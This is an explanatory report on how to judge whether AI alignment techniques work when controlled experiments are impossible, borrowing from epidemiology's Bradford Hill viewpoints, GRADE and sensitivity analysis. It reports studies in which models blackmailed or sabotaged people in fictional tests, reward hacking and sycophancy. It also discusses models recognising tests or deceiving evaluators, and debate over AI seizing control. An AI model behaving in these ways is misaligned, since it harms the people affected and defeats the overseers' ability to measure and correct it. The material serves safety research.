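# What evidence standard should alignment techniques meet when controlled experiments are impossible?

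## What about an alignment technique can and cannot be tested?

An alignment technique is a training or design method meant to make an AI system do what its developers intend and avoid harmful behavior. Most current techniques apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Some change the text a model learns from during pretraining, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict the next word. Others come later, when developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly.

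The efficacy of a technique is how much it changes the frequency of an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Efficacy is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe that counterfactual, so every method of measurement must find a substitute for it.

Suppose a developer puts a model through 1,000 test runs, and in 80 of them the model takes a prohibited action, such as deleting records that its instructions protect. The developer then trains the model with a new technique and repeats the tests, and the prohibited action occurs in 4 of 1,000 runs. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this drop from 8% to 0.4%. If nothing relevant had changed and the runs were independent, each of the 84 prohibited actions would have been equally likely to fall in either batch, and the probability of four or fewer falling in the second would be about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>.

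So something lowered the rate, but it need not have been the technique. Perhaps the developer also improved the model's general training data between the two batches. The version that received the technique would then be the version that received the better data, and the data would be a confounder: a factor that influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome, and so can imitate an effect. Write A for the old version and B for the new one, $Y_1$ for the rate of prohibited actions with the technique and $Y_0$ for the rate without it. Then

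$$Y_1(B) - Y_0(A) = [Y_1(B) - Y_0(B)] + [Y_0(B) - Y_0(A)]$$

The developer sees only the left side, a fall of 76 per 1,000. The first bracket is the technique's efficacy, and the second is the effect the other changes would have had on their own. If the better data alone would have brought the rate down to 30 per 1,000, the technique accounts for 26 of the 76 and the data for 50.

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who or what receives the treatment, makes the second bracket zero on average. When a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, age, diet and factors the doctors never thought to measure spread evenly across both groups, apart from accidental imbalances that shrink as the groups grow. The observed difference between the groups therefore estimates the effect of the treatment.

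### What researchers can test

Unlike doctors, alignment researchers can copy their subject, so two training runs can start from the same saved model and differ in only one respect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that were pretrained separately on data that differed only in the text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models were given scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the same addition cut the rate from 40% to 6%. The error bars cover eight variations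 of the prompt, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

Matched controls can test whether a change in a model's behaviour comes from the content of its training or from further training of any kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used them in a benchmark of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. All but one of the harmful training sets had a twin with the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. On average, the harmful sets raised the benchmark's measure of misconduct by 0.229 more than their twins, which had almost no effect. The invented developer could give a copy of the original model the same general data and the same amount of training, with neutral material in place of the technique. If the copy still takes the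 prohibited action in about 80 runs of 1,000, the improvement can be attributed to the technique.

Comparisons of this sort can distinguish between quite similar techniques. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the AI company Anthropic on a fault in its Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people when a fictional test scenario gave them a motive. Training one such model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

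Prompts are even easier to control. A model carries no memory from one test run to the next unless someone supplies it, so researchers can randomly assign a wording to each of thousands of runs. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI character in one scenario and found far more misconduct when the name was not Claude.

A claim about an alignment technique has to specify the outcome, because the same technique can improve one outcome and worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods that train a model to answer related questions consistently to 108 models with deliberately implanted faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) and increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

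Full randomised trials with people as subjects also exist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for studies that randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system. Such a trial could show whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, and whether teaching the model to refuse removes that help. It does not measure what a model does when acting on its own. The guidelines also list problems that are rare in drug trials, such as that members of the control group may secretly use AI or the supplier may update the model partway through.

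Two of the framework's distinctions also apply to experiments on models. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference observed in the study. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other systems and settings. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The framework's proposed sentence template requires authors to state their scope. Adapted to the invented example, it would read roughly, "On these scenarios, training this model with the technique cut the prohibited action from 80 to 4 in 1,000, compared with a copy trained the same way without it, and any wider claim needs further evidence."

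The target claim, which developers and the public care about, is that a technique prevents serious harm from the systems and situations that matter, rather than only lowering a test score. Researchers can often establish in the laboratory what caused a lower score, but even a well-run experiment can fail to establish the target claim. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a proposed remedy for emergent misalignment, diluting the harmful training examples with harmless ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on various mixtures of insecure program code and ordinary helpful conversation, three times for each mixture. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembles the harmful training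 data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. Dilution had caused the low scores on the standard test without removing the misaligned behavior.

### What lies out of reach

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. A crash test resembles a real crash, driving on a quiet road tends to reveal a faulty steering wheel, and the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Alignment techniques lack these advantages for four reasons.

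Researchers cannot directly test whether a technique prevents an AI system from seizing control, because they cannot allow that catastrophe to happen. A controlled trial would need a comparison group of capable systems without the technique, each with a real opportunity to seize control. Karnofsky compares the problem to that of King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still held the crown and learned how they would treat him without it only after giving it away. Researchers can stage a fictional opportunity, as Kutasov and colleagues did, and record what the model does. Such a test is permissible because the harm is imaginary, but for the same reason it gives only indirect evidence of what the model would do with a real opportunity.

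The systems of greatest concern do not exist yet. Karnofsky compares research on present models to medical research done only on mice. The comparison is outdated in one respect, because Karnofsky wrote when models showed little deception or manipulation to study, and Claude's use of blackmail in a fictional scenario is a reasonable example of both. It still holds for abilities that no present system has. A result on today's model is evidence about future models only to the extent that they share whatever made the technique work, and researchers often do not know what that was.

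Developers seldom repeat a frontier training run, one that produces a model at the leading edge of capability, with a single change, because it takes too much money and time. Each of the small models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and frontier models need vastly more. Companies also improve many things at once. Anthropic's production models have behaved much better since Claude Opus 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the methods they describe together with other improvements to training data, training environments and rewards. Their clean comparisons come from further training of existing models, a shortcut that leaves some questions untested. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an attempt to automate the search for remedies to ten known faults, did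 not test whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks, which a commercial model may well undergo.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and some now try to measure it. Karnofsky points out that if a change in training leads to fewer observed cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when deception would be detected. All three would produce the same drop, and all three are compatible with the 4 in 1,000 in the invented example. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because both groups take the same test.

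A parachute trial illustrates how some experiments are possible only where they are harmless. Scientific American recounts that a satirical 2003 article invited the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine to take part in a randomised trial of the parachute, and that the medical journal BMJ published such a trial in its Christmas 2018 issue. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh et al., 2018) screened 92 aircraft passengers and enrolled 23, who were randomly assigned to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. They jumped from parked aircraft, from a mean height of 0.6 metres, and no one in either group died or suffered a major injury. The passengers who did not take part were at a mean height of 9,146 metres and travelling at 800 kilometres an hour.

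The parachute trial is hard to fault as a study of jumps from 0.6 metres. It illustrates how, when people already believe that a treatment works, a trial may attract only those with little to gain from it. Alignment researchers deliberately select even more strictly, choosing models and settings in which failure hurts nobody. The parachute trial missed a benefit that appears at altitude. Tests on weak models can also err in the other direction, by finding a benefit that disappears in stronger models. People trust parachutes anyway because of physics and what happens to those who fall without one. Epidemiologists have rules for judgements of that kind, the best known being the nine viewpoints that Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965.

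### The "first critical try"

Researchers have long disagreed about how much harmless experiments can teach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimistic case in June 2022 in an essay that MIRI now publishes as *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide a lot of information beforehand, but once the powerful ones are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Whatever training achieved in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones, where some faults may appear for the first time. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. If deception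 emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will appear only after it has begun. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work when the real problems appear.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agrees that there is a critical try but argues that researchers can learn about alignment before it, and thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the existence of a critical try with the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand. Researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures and learn by trial and error, and they can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Developers will also train systems continuously as capabilities grow, so there need not be a single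 leap from weak to strong systems. Christiano worries instead that companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so failures in the marketplace will not force them to solve it in time, and that some of the largest questions will depend more on careful reasoning than on feedback.

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but people don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely. People have also done hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practising in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern depends on whether AI offers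 such settings. When the argument resumed in 2026 beneath the essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a critic wrote that the disagreement had to be about how much carries over, and that the essay did not settle this. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the question had always been whether researchers learn enough in advance, not whether they learn anything.

Both comments make the dispute one about external validity, which experiments have begun to test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas, and its own conduct improved when it faced dilemmas as an agent, a setting quite unlike the training. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also reduced misconduct on the test, but not in separate audits. Dubiński and colleagues found that good behaviour did not persist when the format of the answer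 changed. Transfer therefore varies a good deal even among present models, and across changes far smaller than the change from a system that cannot overpower its operators to one that can.

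## How does epidemiology judge causes without a randomised trial?

Epidemiologists study how often diseases occur in different groups of people, and why. They usually cannot run a randomised trial. For example, they could not make a random half of a factory's workers breathe dust for thirty years. They could only compare how often illness occurred in workers who had breathed the dust and in those who had not, then judge whether the dust had caused it.

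Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, took up that decision in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), an address to doctors who specialised in workplace diseases. Hill started from an association too clear to attribute to chance and asked what else to consider before calling it causal. He treated an exposure as a cause if changing it would change how often the illness occurs. Whether an alignment technique works is the same kind of question. Hill offered nine viewpoints from which to study an association: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

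### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill considered the strength of an association first. Percival Pott, an eighteenth-century surgeon, traced scrotal cancer to chimney sweeping by comparing patients' occupations, which he could do because the excess among sweeps was enormous. Even in the 1910s, sweeps died of it at some 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at 20 to 30 times. For something other than smoking to explain those differences, it would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that investigators should easily have noticed it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill thought the evidence for a causal link was good there too, but admitted that diet or lack of exercise could much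 more easily explain a difference of that size.

Hill measured the strength of an association by the rate ratio, the frequency of an outcome in one group divided by its frequency in another. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses that received grossly polluted water from the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, and 5 per 10,000 houses that received sewage-free water from the Lambeth Company. Cholera deaths were uncommon even in the houses with polluted water, but they were 14 times as common as in the houses with clean water, and a rival explanation has to account for that ratio. Hill added that a weak association can still be causal, as with the meningococcus, which causes meningitis in only a few of the people who carry it. For an alignment technique, the corresponding ratio is the rate of misconduct with the technique divided by the rate without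 it. If 80 prohibited actions per 1,000 runs fall to 4, the ratio is 0.05.

Consistency means that different people have found the association in different places and by different methods. By 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General had 29 retrospective studies of smoking and lung cancer, which start from patients and look back at their habits, and 7 prospective ones, which record people's habits and then follow them to see who falls ill. Hill cared more about that variety than about the number of studies, and he borrowed an example to show why. In it, researchers ask patients who need surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent domestic crises, and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients may therefore report more crises even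 if crises do not cause ulcers, and every exact repetition of the study will contain the same error. Agreement that an alignment technique works would be most convincing if different teams found the benefit with different kinds of test, on models from different developers.

Hill did not insist that a finding be repeated before inferring a cause. His example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when about one death was expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one was expected. Hill knew of no similar study and saw no difficulty in drawing a conclusion without one.

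Specificity was part of the reason. Cancers outside the lungs and nose appeared on 11 death certificates, against 10 or 11 expected, and all other causes accounted for 67 deaths, against 72 expected. The excess of lung and nose cancers occurred entirely among men who worked in the chemical processes. Poverty or general ill health would be very unlikely to produce an excess of only these cancers, and only among men in one part of the works. Hill warned against relying too much on specificity, because one cause can have many effects. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, so anyone who insisted that a cause produce a single disease would have wrongly ruled it out. An alignment technique would show specificity if it reduced the misconduct it targets but left, for example, arithmetic errors unchanged, since a general improvement in the model would reduce both.

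Temporality concerns whether the supposed cause came before the effect. If tuberculosis is common in some occupation, the work may spread it, or people who are prone to it or already ill may choose that work. Hill thought this problem would not arise often. Developers can check for it by asking whether misconduct began to fall only after they introduced a technique or was already falling in earlier versions of the model.

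A biological gradient, or dose-response, means that more exposure goes with more of the effect. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added a great deal to the case that smoking causes lung cancer, though a higher rate in light smokers than in heavy ones would not necessarily have destroyed that case. He also noted that investigators often lack a good measure of dose. The counterpart for an alignment technique would be misconduct that falls step by step as developers add more of the training.

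Plausibility, coherence and analogy all draw on existing knowledge. Hill welcomed a plausible biological mechanism but did not require one, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. Lice carry typhus, for example, but a nineteenth-century prize essayist thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on the vermin of the sick. An alignment technique is plausible in Hill's sense if researchers can explain how the training would change the model's behaviour.

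Coherence means that the causal explanation does not seriously conflict with known facts. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer fit the facts that both had risen together over a generation, that smokers' airways showed abnormal tissue, and that cigarette smoke contained substances that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. But Hill would not let a lack of laboratory evidence overturn observations in people. Arsenic causes skin cancer in humans, yet nobody had produced it in another animal, and the thirty years that passed before Robert Koch isolated the cholera bacterium did not really weaken Snow's case. A benefit from an alignment technique should likewise fit other findings about the same model, including measurements of its internal workings.

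Hill accepted arguments from analogy only "in some circumstances". Because thalidomide and rubella had harmed unborn children, he would accept slighter evidence that another drug or virus was harmful in pregnancy. Developers might similarly require somewhat less evidence for a technique that closely resembles a proven one.

The strongest support may come from experiment, which Hill thought possible only occasionally. He had in mind deliberate changes more than randomised trials, such as employers reducing dust or people giving up smoking, after which investigators check whether the illness declines. The nickel refinery had altered its works in 1923, long before anyone recognised a special hazard. No man who joined afterwards had developed nasal cancer, although those men had also had less time to develop it. Alignment researchers are much better placed to run experiments than Hill was, because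 they can copy the model they are studying.

### From hazards to remedies

Nearly all of Hill's examples are harms, whereas an alignment technique is meant to be a remedy. This hardly changes the arithmetic, since a tenfold reduction in risk is a rate ratio of 0.1, instead of 10 for a tenfold increase. The reason for the exposure matters more. Men in the nickel works were exposed to a cancer risk because of their jobs, and nobody was changing the rest of their lives to increase that risk. Developers adopt a technique to reduce misconduct, and they usually try everything else they can think of at the same time, so we should expect confounders that make the technique look more effective than it is.

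A hazard also produces cases that can be counted, and the evidence against the refinery was 27 deaths from two cancers. Showing that a remedy prevents cases requires knowing how many to expect without it. Hill could estimate expected deaths from national death rates. AI developers have no comparable record of how often models without a given technique would misbehave in real use, so they must build their own comparison group.

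Hill required different amounts of evidence depending on the consequences of being wrong, and those consequences also differ here. A factory that wrongly blames an oil replaces it unnecessarily, while a developer that wrongly credits an alignment technique keeps relying on it.

### Hill's closing question

Hill thought that none of his nine viewpoints could settle by itself whether an association was causal, and that none was indispensable. He offered them to help answer one question: "is there any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect?"

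Hill left the question in words, but Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns it into a ratio. Write $T$ for the hypothesis that the technique works, $R$ for a rival explanation and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

Here $P(T)/P(R)$ is the odds before anyone sees the evidence, and $P(E \mid T)/P(E \mid R)$, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the evidence multiplies them. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the technique works and 0.4 under the rival explanation. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double. Even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the technique, while odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, which still favours the rival. If the evidence also had a probability of 0.8 under the rival explanation, the odds would not change, even though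 the evidence fits the technique well.

The likelihood ratio helps explain why Hill treated specificity as strong evidence for causation but gave its absence little weight. Suppose a true cause produces a specific pattern 10% of the time and a confounder produces one 1% of the time. Finding the pattern then multiplies the odds of causation by 10, but failing to find it multiplies them by only 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. The ratio also helps explain why Hill gave little weight to repeating a study with the same design. If the first ulcer study found more crises because of its hernia patients, a second such study would probably do so too. The repeat result is about as likely under the error as under causation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

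In the invented case where prohibited actions fell from 80 to 4, there are at least three possible explanations. The technique may have made the model behave better in general, the developer's better training data may have caused the fall, or the technique may have taught the model to recognise tests. A large fall is expected under all three, so it does little to distinguish them. Suppose a matched copy, trained with the better data but not the technique, still takes the prohibited action about 80 times in 1,000. If this result has a probability of 0.9 when the technique is responsible and 0.03 when the data are, it shifts the odds between those two explanations by a factor of 30 in favour of the technique. It does not shift the odds between general improvement and test recognition, because under both explanations a copy without the technique would keep misbehaving.

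A significance test addresses only one alternative explanation, chance. If the nickel workers had died independently at national rates, with one lung cancer death expected, the probability of 16 or more would have been about 2 in 10<sup>14</sup>, which effectively rules out chance. Hill thought researchers had come to rely too much on such tests. In an early study of Lancashire cotton mills, he had found that workers who tended the machines that cleaned raw cotton had over three times as much respiratory illness as others in the same mills, but no more illness of other kinds. He published 36 tables of results and, looking back, could not find a significance test in any of them.

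People have to supply the probabilities and think of the rival explanations. Some critics of the smoking evidence said only that an unknown factor might exist, and Hill felt entitled to reject that objection if nobody could detect such a factor or reasonably infer a specific one. His reply assumes that the hidden factor would be conspicuous, as anything that could imitate a tenfold effect of smoking ought to be. But a model's ability to recognise a test could account for a twentyfold fall in misconduct without being conspicuous.

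### The misuse of the list as a scorecard

Many later users treated Hill's viewpoints as a checklist, the "Bradford Hill criteria". In *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria*, Savitz, Pearce and Rothman (2025) object that people still misuse the list as criteria "to be scored and summed". They argue that no algorithm, including this one, can produce a causal conclusion. Hill himself rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" in the original address.

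The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer shows how a scorecard can go wrong. Several case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not, found that the risk rose with coffee consumption. In one study described in *GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023), people who drank one or two cups a day had 2.1 times the risk of abstainers, rising to 2.8 times for three or four cups and 3.2 times for five or more. The link would have scored points for being fairly strong, for having a clear gradient and for appearing in more than one study. Prospective studies later showed that coffee was not the cause. Murad and colleagues blame smoking, which raises the risk of pancreatic cancer and is more common among heavier coffee drinkers. But by their own figures, even 40 cigarettes a day only about doubles the risk, which is too weak an effect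 to produce a ratio of 3.2 by itself, so some other bias or chance must have contributed. Adding up points would not have revealed any of this, because investigators had to work out how smoking would affect the risk estimates.

Savitz and colleagues recommend that kind of work. Hill used the strength of an association and its dose-response gradient as indirect hints that confounding was unlikely, whereas researchers can now estimate directly how much bias a particular confounder would produce. They can also compare studies whose methods have different weaknesses and look for informative disagreements between them. On this view, a causal conclusion is a tentative explanation that becomes more credible as competing explanations fail.

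Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, keep more of Hill's list but base it on newer frameworks. One is the potential outcomes framework, which generalises the counterfactual comparison behind efficacy. A fair comparison needs exchangeable groups, meaning groups that would have had the same results under the same treatment. Another is the causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their simplified example asks whether alcohol causes active tuberculosis. Arrows run from overcrowded housing to both drinking and tuberculosis. Drinkers would therefore have more tuberculosis even if alcohol had no effect, so investigators must compare people in similar housing. In a diagram for an alignment technique, the developer's general effort to improve a model would similarly need arrows to both the use of the technique and the rate of misconduct.

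Strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment survive this reconstruction mostly intact. A strong association matters because it makes some confounders unlikely, and a diagram makes researchers state the mechanism they find plausible so that others can dispute it. Randomisation is valuable because it makes groups exchangeable. Shimonovich and colleagues split consistency into two questions: whether an effect would carry over to a different population, and whether studies disagree for unexplained reasons. An effect can be real in the population studied even if it doesn't carry over to another.

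They replace specificity with a more useful test, which looks at an outcome that the confounder could affect but the exposure could not. For example, overcrowding might cause head lice, but alcohol does not. If drinkers still have more head lice after investigators adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the tuberculosis result is suspect too. The arithmetic errors mentioned above would provide the same check for an alignment technique. The team thinks dose-response adds less than people often assume, since confounders easily produce it, and finds little clear use for coherence or analogy.

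Their third tool, the "causal pie", represents each combination of factors that is enough to produce an outcome. It shows why the strength of a cause is not fixed. The rate ratio for one cause shrinks as other causes of the same outcome become more common. For the same reason, a technique that removes one source of misconduct will look very effective on a test where that source dominates and weak on a test where other sources do.

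### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Hill offered no procedure for reaching a verdict. The most widely used procedure for this in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted it. GRADE is closer to this report's subject than Hill's list in one respect, because its users mostly ask whether treatments work.

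Under the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), reviewers first specify the population, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter to patients. They then collect the studies and rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and a very low rating means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because treated and untreated people may differ in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove.

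Reviewers next look for reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. There are five:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as missing outcomes or assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency:** differences between the studies' results that nobody can explain.
- **Indirectness:** a mismatch between the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies and those in the question.
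- **Imprecision:** too few patients or events to pin the effect down.
- **Publication bias:** a tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished.

Indirectness matters most for alignment. Schünemann and colleagues rate evidence down one or two levels when studies measure a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters, and generally two levels when the only evidence comes from animals. In one example, good randomised trials had shown that antiviral drugs work against seasonal influenza. A panel considering avian influenza rated the same trials low, two levels down, because the avian virus might respond much less to the drugs.

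Publication bias is a particular danger when the maker of a treatment also tests it. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive.

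Observational evidence can also move up. The full version of GRADE allows three grounds for this, the first of which has two thresholds.

| Ground for raising the rating | Condition | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Rate ratio above 2 or below 0.5 | 1 |
| Very large effect | Rate ratio above 5 or below 0.2 | 2 |
| Dose-response | A credible gradient | 1 |
| Confounding in the opposite direction | All plausible remaining confounders would have shrunk the observed effect, or would have created a false one where studies found none | 1 |

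The thresholds for large effects come from modelling studies, which suggest that confounding is unlikely to explain a ratio above 2 and very unlikely to explain one above 5. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues consider this enough to raise the evidence one level, to moderate. They note that some remedies were never formally studied because patients had almost always done badly before the remedies were introduced and did so much better afterwards. Insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis and adrenaline for anaphylactic shock are examples.

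Since 2023, GRADE has no longer treated a dose-response gradient as enough by itself to raise a rating. Murad and colleagues tell reviewers to check first that the gradient is credible, above all that the analysis was sound and that confounding did not create the pattern, and then to raise the rating by at most one level. Two doses are too few to establish a gradient. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in observational studies, now start those studies at high certainty, but they usually take off at least two levels, so the final rating is much the same as before.

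Core GRADE, a simplified version that appeared in 2025, keeps the same thresholds for large effects but lists only two reasons for raising a rating: large effects and dose-response. It also encourages reviewers to see certainty as a continuum, as Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Core GRADE unpacked*. Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues (2026) give guidance on when observational studies can supplement or replace randomised trials.

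Under these rules, a reviewer would give the invented developer's first result little credit. Comparing the new model with the old one is like giving every patient the new drug and comparing them with patients from earlier years. Guyatt and colleagues regard such comparisons as almost always at high risk of bias, so the reviewer would lower the rating from low to very low. The rate ratio of 0.05 is far beyond the threshold for raising the rating two levels, but Core GRADE users consider raising a rating only for studies they have not already marked down.

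The matched-copy experiment would be rated much higher. With enough repeated training runs, randomly assigned to receive the technique or not, the evidence could start at high and might stay there for a claim about those scenarios and that model. For the target claim, the reviewer would have to rate the same experiment down for indirectness, because it uses a test score in place of serious harm and a present model in place of later ones. If that mismatch is as bad as the one between seasonal and avian influenza, the rating falls to low.

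## How large must an effect be before bias cannot explain it?

Doctors sometimes accept a treatment without a randomised trial, as they did with insulin, because patients do far better than anyone could have expected without it. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to work out how much better patients must do. They treat the effect of a treatment as signal and the expected course of the illness without it as noise. The noise is lowest when an illness is stable or worsens steadily. Migraine and asthma come and go by themselves, so a patient who improves after taking a drug may have improved anyway.

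### Signal and noise

Their simplest case is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count half a removal in those two hours instead of none, which avoids dividing by zero, so the rate ratio is

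$$\frac{1/1}{0.5/720} = 1440$$

If the kiss did nothing, the chance that the bead would come out in that particular period is 1 in 720, or about 0.0014.

The second case, laser treatment of a portwine stain, works more slowly. The stain is a birthmark that hardly changes after childhood. If one has looked the same for ten years and then fades within three months of treatment, one improvement in 3 months is compared with half an improvement in 120 months, which gives a ratio of 80. The third case is heartburn, which fluctuates, treated by fundoplication, an operation that wraps the top of the stomach round the gullet. In an early series of patients, 95% had abnormal test results before the operation and 5% had them afterwards, a ratio of about 20. The exact counts give 22, with a 95% interval from 9.8 to 49.

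Glasziou and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that the rate ratio should be above 10 and the probability that the treated and untreated results come from the same population should be below 0.01. They chose 10 partly because simulations suggested that a confounder would need implausibly strong links to both treatment and outcome to produce a ratio beyond 5 to 10. They also note that the non-randomised studies that badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene found ratios of only about 2.

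A single portwine stain meets only one of the two conditions. The chance that it would fade in that particular three-month period, calculated as for the bead, is about 1 in 40, which is above 0.01. Glasziou and colleagues suggest removing the remaining doubt by photographing the stain every three months and asking examiners who do not know the dates to pick the best photograph. This guards against a doctor seeing an improvement that isn't there, an error that is possible however large the ratio is.

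The invented developer's result passes easily. The fall from 80 to 4 prohibited actions is a ratio of 20, with a 95% interval from about 7.4 to 54, and the probability of so large a fall by chance is far below 0.01. The noise, meaning how much the count would have changed without the technique, is harder to judge. A model that nobody retrains is as stable as a portwine stain, and on the same tests it will keep taking the prohibited action in about 8% of runs. But the developer also trained the new version on better data, which might have reduced prohibited actions without the technique, just as a patient who is already recovering might improve without treatment.

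### How strong would a confounder have to be?

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 by calculating how powerful such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by $b$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers carry it, the rate ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

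$$\frac{1+(b-1)p_1}{1+(b-1)p_0}$$

This fraction can never exceed $p_1/p_0$ or $b$. One large study found that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.73 times the rate of non-smokers. To explain that ratio, the gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers, which is Cornfield's inequality, and multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 10.73. Nobody had identified such a factor, and according to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), Cornfield's team concluded that confounding alone could not explain the association.

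Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, showed that even a gene meeting both conditions might be too weak. Write $a$ for $p_1/p_0$. For given values of $a$ and $b$, the fraction is largest when every smoker carries the gene, so that $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 1/a$. Substituting these values gives the most that the gene could inflate the ratio:

$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

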